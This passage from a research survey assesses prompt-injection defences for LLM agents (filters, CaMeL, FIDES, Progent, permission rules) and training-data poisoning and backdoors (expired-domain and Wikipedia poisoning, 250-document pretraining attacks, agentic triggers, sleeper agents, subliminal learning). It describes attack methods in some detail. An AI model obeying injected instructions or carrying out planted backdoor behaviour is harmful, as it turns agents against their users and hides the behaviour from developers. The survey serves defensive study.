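On Gemma-4-12B, RAISED reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. A newer version of SecAlign gave almost the same protection but reduced task completion to 77.3%. In AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks more often require the agent to follow legitimate outside instructions, completion fell from 61.7% to 60.0% with RAISED and to 45.6% with SecAlign.

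Dhouib and colleagues do not claim that RAISED is robust against adaptive attacks. They tried PISmith against their models, but in most cases it never found a first success to learn from. They do not count this as evidence that RAISED works, because PISmith's failure shows little about what a better attacker could do. Many developers of earlier defences tested them less rigorously and still drew stronger conclusions.

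### Do imperfect filters still raise an attacker's costs?

Few security measures are perfect, and a filter may still be worth having if it makes attacks slower or less reliable. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as a limited part of a broader defence. Many of the injections that researchers have found on public websites are copies of a few templates, which a filter can learn to recognise. However, the filter will add little protection if the model behind it already ignores such text.

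PIGuard seems to add little work for an attacker who practises first. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program typically needed 13 queries to break an undefended agent and 46 to break one with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios in which it succeeded. Such an attacker can easily make 46 attempts, then send the successful text to many victims. PIGuard also stopped the program completely in 29% of scenarios, which could protect some users.

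Adding a second filter helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest, because an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it passes both. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks independently would together miss only 1%, but that figure doesn't account for repeated rewriting. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past combinations of filters.

Whether a filter is worth using therefore depends on what the agent can do when the filter fails. If the agent only summarises public articles, a missed injection may produce a bad summary, and blocking most attacks may be enough. If it can send money or confidential files, one missed attack in a thousand could be too many. Such an agent also needs limits on its actions that still hold after the model has followed an injected instruction.

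## Can an AI agent be designed so that injected instructions do little damage?

Filters and training aim to stop a model from obeying injected instructions. Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey them, and limit the damage when it does. The software that runs the model's tool calls can check each call against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected instructions are.

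### Permissions, isolation and confirmation

The oldest of these limits is least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six agencies from five countries wrote together, describes typical mistakes, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the user's. In another example, an agent that installs security updates can write anywhere on company computers. A dishonest employee asks it to apply an update and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. An injected instruction could cause the same deletion. If the agent could write only where the updates go, the deletion would fail no matter who asked for it.

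Isolation keeps an agent away from things it could damage or leak. A research agent, for example, can run in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts, on a machine with no company files. An attacker may still take control of the agent, but will have little to damage or steal.

Some agents need dangerous permissions to be useful. An email assistant, for example, must be able to send email. Developers can make the software ask the user for confirmation before a risky action. For an email, the request should show the recipient and contents from the tool call rather than the model's summary, because a model that has followed an injected instruction may describe the action misleadingly.

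In October 2025, Meta turned these measures into a simple rule for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the last property also covers harm that doesn't involve sending data to the attacker, such as deleting files. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details would ask before booking or paying. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems would read only text from authors the company trusts.

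The Rule of Two is easy to apply, but an agent can satisfy it and still do harm. If an agent reads strangers' emails alongside private ones and can only answer the user, an injection can still make the answer wrong. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent this.

### Separating planning from reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a stricter requirement in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They propose several design patterns to meet this requirement, all of which limit the tasks an agent can do. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

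A company following this principle would build an agent for a particular job. For example, an agent that sorts complaints might be able to choose one of five departments for each complaint and do nothing else. Instructions injected into a complaint could then, at worst, send it to the wrong department.

Using two models allows more flexibility. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tools, but is not given untrusted text. A reading model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), two of the best-known secure designs, CaMeL and FIDES, implement it.

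### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, derives a program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The agent would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request and writes a program with four steps: open the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and email it to that address.
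2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the notes to the reading model, which returns an address and a name.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. The address came from the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes may have chosen it. The document's label lists the people who have access to it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. A sensible policy here would allow the email only if the recipient may already read the document. If the check fails, the agent stops or asks the user.

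Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. If the attacker adds an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the reading model may try to follow it, but it has no tools and the program contains no such step. The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with another. The program would then run as written and send the document to the wrong person, so separating the two models is not enough. The policy check stops this attack because the new recipient has no permission to read the document.

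The attacker could also change the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read. That attack would pass the check, and Bob would receive the wrong file.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that text the agent reads cannot add a step to the program, and that no value reaches a tool in a way the policy forbids. Like the protection of a parameterised query, this guarantee holds however an attack is worded, but it depends on correct policies and labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* adds that such designs assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

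Even with correct policies, some private information can leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page once for every unpaid invoice, the page's owner can learn the number of invoices by counting the visits. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two indirect leaks in CaMeL.

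Narisetty and colleagues also report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that none of the attacks covered by its guarantee succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent. Developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it.

### FIDES and the cost of strict labels

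*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or query the reading model about the contents.

Each piece of data has a label for trust and another for privacy. If the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it. If $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sets of people allowed to read two documents, FIDES allows a message based on both to reach the recipients $R$ only if

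$$R \subseteq S_x \cap S_y.$$

Another policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced it. Developers can relax this policy for part of an action. For instance, they might let an agent send a summary of an untrusted web page if the page influenced neither the decision to send it nor the choice of recipient.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's static attacks, with GPT-4o as the model. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. Without the policy checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could still choose to open the hidden text.

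The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing which types attackers will use, and could mislabel some. The zero result therefore shows only that the checks work when the labels are correct.

The checks also blocked many ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack, then the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

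| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

A company deciding whether to add protection would compare FIDES with an unprotected agent. Across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks on average, and FIDES completed 50%. Costa and colleagues instead emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks.

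Some of this loss came from the model, GPT-4o, which often confused the variables. Replacing it with the reasoning model o1 raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the loss might be smaller with a current one.

### When the text has to decide what happens

A better model cannot recover all the lost tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and add any meeting request to the calendar. The planner cannot determine whether to use the calendar without information from the emails, which an attacker may have written.

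FIDES can restrict the reading model to answering yes or no. The planner receives only that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and names, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. An attacker can create a false meeting this way but cannot make the agent email a stranger. This design needs a policy exception for decisions based on a single untrusted answer. Costa and colleagues left the feature out of their benchmark test, so its effect on the results is unknown.

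The method works only if the developer can list the possible choices in advance. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In one such task, FIDES blocked a payment from being scheduled because the file was untrusted, so the user's task failed even with no attacker. Asking the user to approve the payment would let the agent continue, but the user would then have to recognize a bad payment.

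### Progent's rules on tool calls

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), takes less work to install because it adds a check between an existing agent and its tools. It compares each tool call against a set of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. To carry out the list, the agent must post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that let the agent read the emails and post the summary. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but the call fails because no rule allows it to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

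An attacker might also fool the model that proposes the rules. To prevent this, Progent compares each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The model may remove permissions on its own, but someone has to approve any new ones. A logic solver makes the comparison, so hostile text can't influence it. This guarantees that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but its existing permissions may still be unsafe.

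Progent doesn't track where an input came from. If a rule allows payments to any account, Progent will allow a payment to an account number taken from a stranger's email. CaMeL or FIDES could block that payment, given a suitable policy, because they would label the number as untrusted.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules, Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every new permission in this test, to imitate a careless user. The approval guarantee therefore gave no protection, and the low rate depended on GPT-4o proposing sensible rules against attacks that were not written to fool it. When the first set of rules was never updated, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every new permission, it was zero.

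### A test aimed at Progent

Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had mostly tested these designs with static attacks. Filters had also looked strong against static attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty's team therefore wrote an attack on the model that writes Progent's rules. The injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it.

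They ran the test three times on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| AgentDojo environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

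Progent blocked most attacks, but the targeted attack was probably weak. That attack did worse on average than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They used a single handwritten template and did not search automatically for better ones. They also did not test harmful attacks that used only actions the rules already allowed, an obvious next step for an attacker who can't get new permissions.

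The test has other limitations. It used only eight user tasks from each environment, and the office tasks could not show whether Progent helped because the undefended agent never obeyed an injection there. The researchers also develop security tools for agents based on the same approach, and their paper had not been peer reviewed.

Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker also failed to improve on the static attack against Progent with GPT-4o-mini, which provides some independent support. The evidence so far suggests that fixed checks on actions are harder to beat than filters, but Progent has not yet been tested against a search as strong as the one that broke the filters.

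Narisetty and colleagues also found much larger drawbacks to Progent than Shi and colleagues had. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of users' tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small model may have written poor rules, so the agent might complete more tasks if a stronger model wrote them.

### Wrong rules and false information

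All of these designs need a person or a model to decide which actions are acceptable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong, and that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step guards against the second problem only if the approver notices it.

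Labels can be wrong too. If a user copies text from a website into a request, the software will treat that text as trusted, like the user's own words. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

Even correct rules and labels do little against false information that changes an answer without changing any action. Costa and colleagues describe an email that contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. The model that reads the email may obey, and the agent will then send the empty summary to the right person. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices, because the user wanted the agent to make a purchase.

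Such attacks can still cost the user money, even if the agent takes no forbidden action. For example, the user could lose money if the agent accurately repeats a false bank account number from a hostile email and the user then pays into that account.

### Users who approve everything

Asking the user for approval can allow a task that the rules would otherwise block, but frequent requests may teach people to approve them without reading. Costa and colleagues warn of this "confirmation fatigue" and of attackers who deceive the user into agreeing. Meta also warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. Neither source reports how often real users approve a harmful action.

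Progent reduces the number of approval requests. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of proposed rule changes would have added permissions and so needed approval. Approving everything instead of reviewing carefully also made little difference, at 1.0% against zero. That difference probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to make a request look reasonable to a person. An attacker who expected a confirmation box could choose an account name that resembled a regular supplier's.

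Meta points out that some agents run in the background, where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether another AI system could supervise them, but the supervisor might be open to injection too.

### Government advice and current products

Agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April (NSA, 2026). The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. If companies followed this advice literally, few could give an assistant access to an employee's whole mailbox.

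For agents that organisations do adopt, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend several of the measures described above:

- Check an agent's permissions at each request, and give it passwords or keys that expire when the job ends.
- Have the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
- Require approval for actions that would be costly to get wrong, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network.
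- Divide reading, coordinating and acting among separate agents.
- Prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs that record what they did.
- Start with little access and expand it only after testing.

The guidance also suggests considering whether simpler automation, or dropping the process, would be less risky. It reports no experiments on how well its recommendations work together, so it is better evidence of what security agencies consider prudent than of how much protection an organisation would get.

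Some products already use simpler limits, such as the list of approved image sites that EchoLeak got around in Microsoft 365 Copilot. There is much less public evidence that widely used assistants separate planning from reading or label every value. Shi and colleagues added Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands. Developers could therefore add it to real agents, but these tests don't establish whether companies ship products with it.

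OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. These designs depend on that distinction between access and authorisation. However, the guide is advice to customers and does not describe how OpenAI's own agents enforce the distinction.

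## How can training data be poisoned, and how much poison is needed?

An attacker who poisons training data has to plant the material before the developer collects it, often long before anyone uses the model, and has to plant enough to change what the model learns. At least for simple behaviours, experiments since October 2025 give good reason to doubt researchers' long-held assumption that the largest models' huge datasets would protect them by diluting the poison.

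### What the attacker may want

Some attackers may want to make a model worse in general. This is difficult, because neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, and a developer would probably notice a model that did badly on ordinary tests. It is easier to make the model give nonsense answers on one subject.

An attacker may instead want to plant a false claim, for example that one company's vaccine has milder side effects than another's. The model could then repeat it to users who ask related questions, most of whom would have no reason to suspect an attack.

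The third aim is to plant a backdoor, and most of the research is about backdoors. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal one because they rarely include the trigger that activates it.

### How a model learns a backdoor

During pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the next token in each document more probable. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd string of characters, always followed by gibberish. The model predicts these documents better if it learns to produce gibberish after the string. Since the string appears nowhere else, learning this does not worsen its predictions on other documents. The model learns the association the same way it learns to continue a French sentence in French.

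An attacker can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning by adding harmful requests that end with a trigger and receive full answers, while other examples show the model refusing similar requests without the trigger. The model learns to refuse unless the trigger is present.

A trigger can look ordinary. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one trigger is any file path that includes a particular company's name. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91%. The poisoned answers may look harmless too. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that a few fine-tuning examples in which the model replies only "Sure" can lead it to comply with harmful requests.

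### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for an outsider to get material into well-known datasets. The first is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of image addresses and captions. This works because each person who uses such a list downloads the images again from the listed addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images.

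They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images without changing the captions, then trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified the attack's target image 60% of the time. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

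The second method uses Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of it, and the software that made the English snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy most articles. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live site. About 32% of the corrections the researchers studied took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, but acknowledged that edit limits and bans would probably prevent anyone from reaching that figure.

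These costs and rates are now out of date. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed. This check also excludes images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order or delaying each snapshot so that volunteers could correct it first.

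### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker can also post text on websites that belong to others. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the poison into saved copies of pages. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that one open dataset uses to remove repetitive, non-English or poor-quality documents. For a page chosen at random, the chance of inclusion is therefore

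$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, however. An attacker who skipped them would need to post on only about 6,300, provided that the sites accepted the comments and the crawler collected the pages.

The estimate depends on one set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones. Some companies also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Advertisements were a poor route for poisoning because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

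### Fine-tuning data and human feedback

Outsiders have fewer ways to reach fine-tuning data. Developers often buy the examples from contractors, so an attacker could become a contractor or corrupt one. An attacker could also manipulate the ratings people give a model's answers, which developers use to train a second model, called a reward model, that rewards the first. Someone who consistently approves harmful answers containing a trigger could teach the reward model to prefer them. Rando and Tramèr (2023) demonstrated a backdoor of this kind. Researchers have studied what an attacker could do in such a position more than how easily an attacker could obtain one.

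### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest experiments on pretraining poisoning up to that time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. For each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

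The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models.

The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is very high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

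The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. For the largest model, the poisoned share of the training data was therefore

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016=0.00016\%.$$

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues (2024). The table shows what share 250 documents make up and how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1%.

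| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, attackers do not need to produce more of them as datasets grow. Larger datasets may even help attackers, because a developer that collects more of the web also collects from more places where an attacker can post.

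Souly and colleagues suggest that diluting poison with clean data may do less to protect larger models because they learn from fewer examples. Another possible reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they do not contradict what the model has learned about it.

The number of poisoned documents needed may not be exactly constant. The researchers tested only three amounts, so the threshold could rise from, say, 120 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without appearing in the results. That doubling would still be small compared with the roughly twentyfold growth in training data.

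In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original training. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success much better than the share did.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

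Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, in which $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn against using the formula for datasets far outside this range, because other formulas could fit equally well.

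They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. On the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

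The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero once the model had trained on enough clean examples. A fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore a good guide to how much poison is needed only if they are spread through the data, as an outsider's probably would be.

### Are larger models just as vulnerable?

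The largest model in the main experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Souly and colleagues found no sign that the threshold grows with model size, but a trend across four sizes doesn't establish whether this holds for models many times larger.

*ToxScreen* (2026) describes attempts to plant several backdoors in models with up to 70 billion parameters, with uneven results. A backdoor meant to make models misclassify text worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion, but it succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor meant to stop models from refusing requests was weak in models of up to 4 billion parameters but succeeded 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion. One meant to change the sentiment of answers failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Size alone evidently does not determine whether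 a backdoor works, and success with one behaviour does not guarantee success with another.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

Producing gibberish is a nuisance and one of the simplest things to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could make a frontier model steal data with so little text.

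Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared. The attacker could change that program at any time, so a single backdoor could serve many purposes.

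Only the pretraining data was poisoned. The later training had three stages: imitation of good answers, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table shows the results when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. Because an agent may encounter the trigger many times, the researchers mainly report the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The share of single attempts that succeeded is in brackets.

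| Model size | Trigger: a path with the company's name | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.7%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (10.9%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (50.9%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

The backdoor worked much better in the larger models, though results varied widely between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, its success rate ranged from 24% to 84% across the three runs with the path trigger. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

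The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the tasks they appeared with. The path appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a program is a natural step. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything.

The wording of the poison also mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others, such as fake manuals and records of software changes, stated the link between trigger and command as fact. On the largest model, with the path trigger, these succeeded for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues think that later training can easily overwrite a way of responding but may not remove false knowledge. A filter for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective documents.

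However, this attack used far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 of the researchers' short documents. When they tried 2,500 documents with the rare string on the largest model, the attack succeeded for 1.4% of prompts, given 32 attempts at each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a small amount of poison is much less effective when the behaviour is complex and has to survive later training.

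### Does later training remove the poison?

Souly and colleagues did not test their backdoors against a realistic version of the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. As a simple substitute, they took the models backdoored to switch to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero on Pythia, and 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test favoured the defender, who knew the unwanted behaviour, though not its trigger.

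Earlier studies, which Souly and colleagues summarise, had given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining to make a model produce gibberish survived later training, but that those meant to make it answer harmful requests mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a Claude model, including one that made it write insecure code. These survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned privately before answering. Because the researchers controlled the training themselves, the study showed that a backdoor can persist once it is in place, but not that an outsider could create one by posting text on the web.

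The experiment by Hu and colleagues fills part of this gap, because the poison entered only through pretraining. Later training on clean data even made the backdoor easier to activate. With the path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of later training, probably because the model learned only at that stage how users format their tasks. The next two stages hardly changed the rate.

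*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean data substantially reduced the success of backdoor attacks in software-engineering agents. Reinforcement learning afterwards could preserve what remained of a backdoor and sometimes strengthened it, so a developer who measured the backdoor only after fine-tuning might underestimate its strength in the finished agent. Backdoors that were stronger to begin with lasted better.

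False beliefs seem to fade more easily. Graf and colleagues planted short passages favouring one company over a rival, in pairs such as Citroën and Renault, and measured how often models gave the favoured company's name the higher probability. When poison made up 0.1% of tokens, the rate in a 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never been poisoned. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors.

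One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, but its data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger. The comparison can't confirm this because the studies used different models, poison and training. Other claims might also last longer than a mild preference between car makers.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

A model can also pick up a trait from text that does not mention it, which Cloud and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning. A teacher model with some preference or habit generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a student model trained on that data acquires the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that people cannot see the relevant patterns by inspecting the data, and that attackers could use subliminal learning as a form of poisoning.

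Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, combined this effect with a trigger. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. But a copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 others, made for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

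Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training on these examples alone can't separate the two and tends to link German to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better predictor. The trained model then behaves differently whenever the name appears, even in a conversation unrelated to numbers.

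The same thing happened with visible content. The researchers trained models on 600 examples in which each request again included the name Michael and each answer was an outdated bird name from a nineteenth-century book. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the share of nineteenth-century-style answers to prompts mentioning Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%. A developer who tests suspicious data by training on it alone could therefore conclude it is harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

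Dilution does not necessarily help every attack. Its effects were strongest when the clean data closely matched the poison in task and format, and unrelated data weakened them. The attacks also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there was. In the experiment closest to a real safety problem, the poison was examples of cheating on tasks. Adding clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model was given the instruction used with the poisoned examples.

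Hidden traits also pass between models unreliably. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher model's preference for an animal passed to the student in eight new kinds of task. When the task was writing summaries, however, a preference for whales almost always passed and one for giraffes never did. Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass only if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. An attacker can easily arrange this if the developer plans to fine-tune a public model, but it is much harder if the developer keeps the original weights private.

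## Has training data been poisoned in practice, and can the damage be found or removed?

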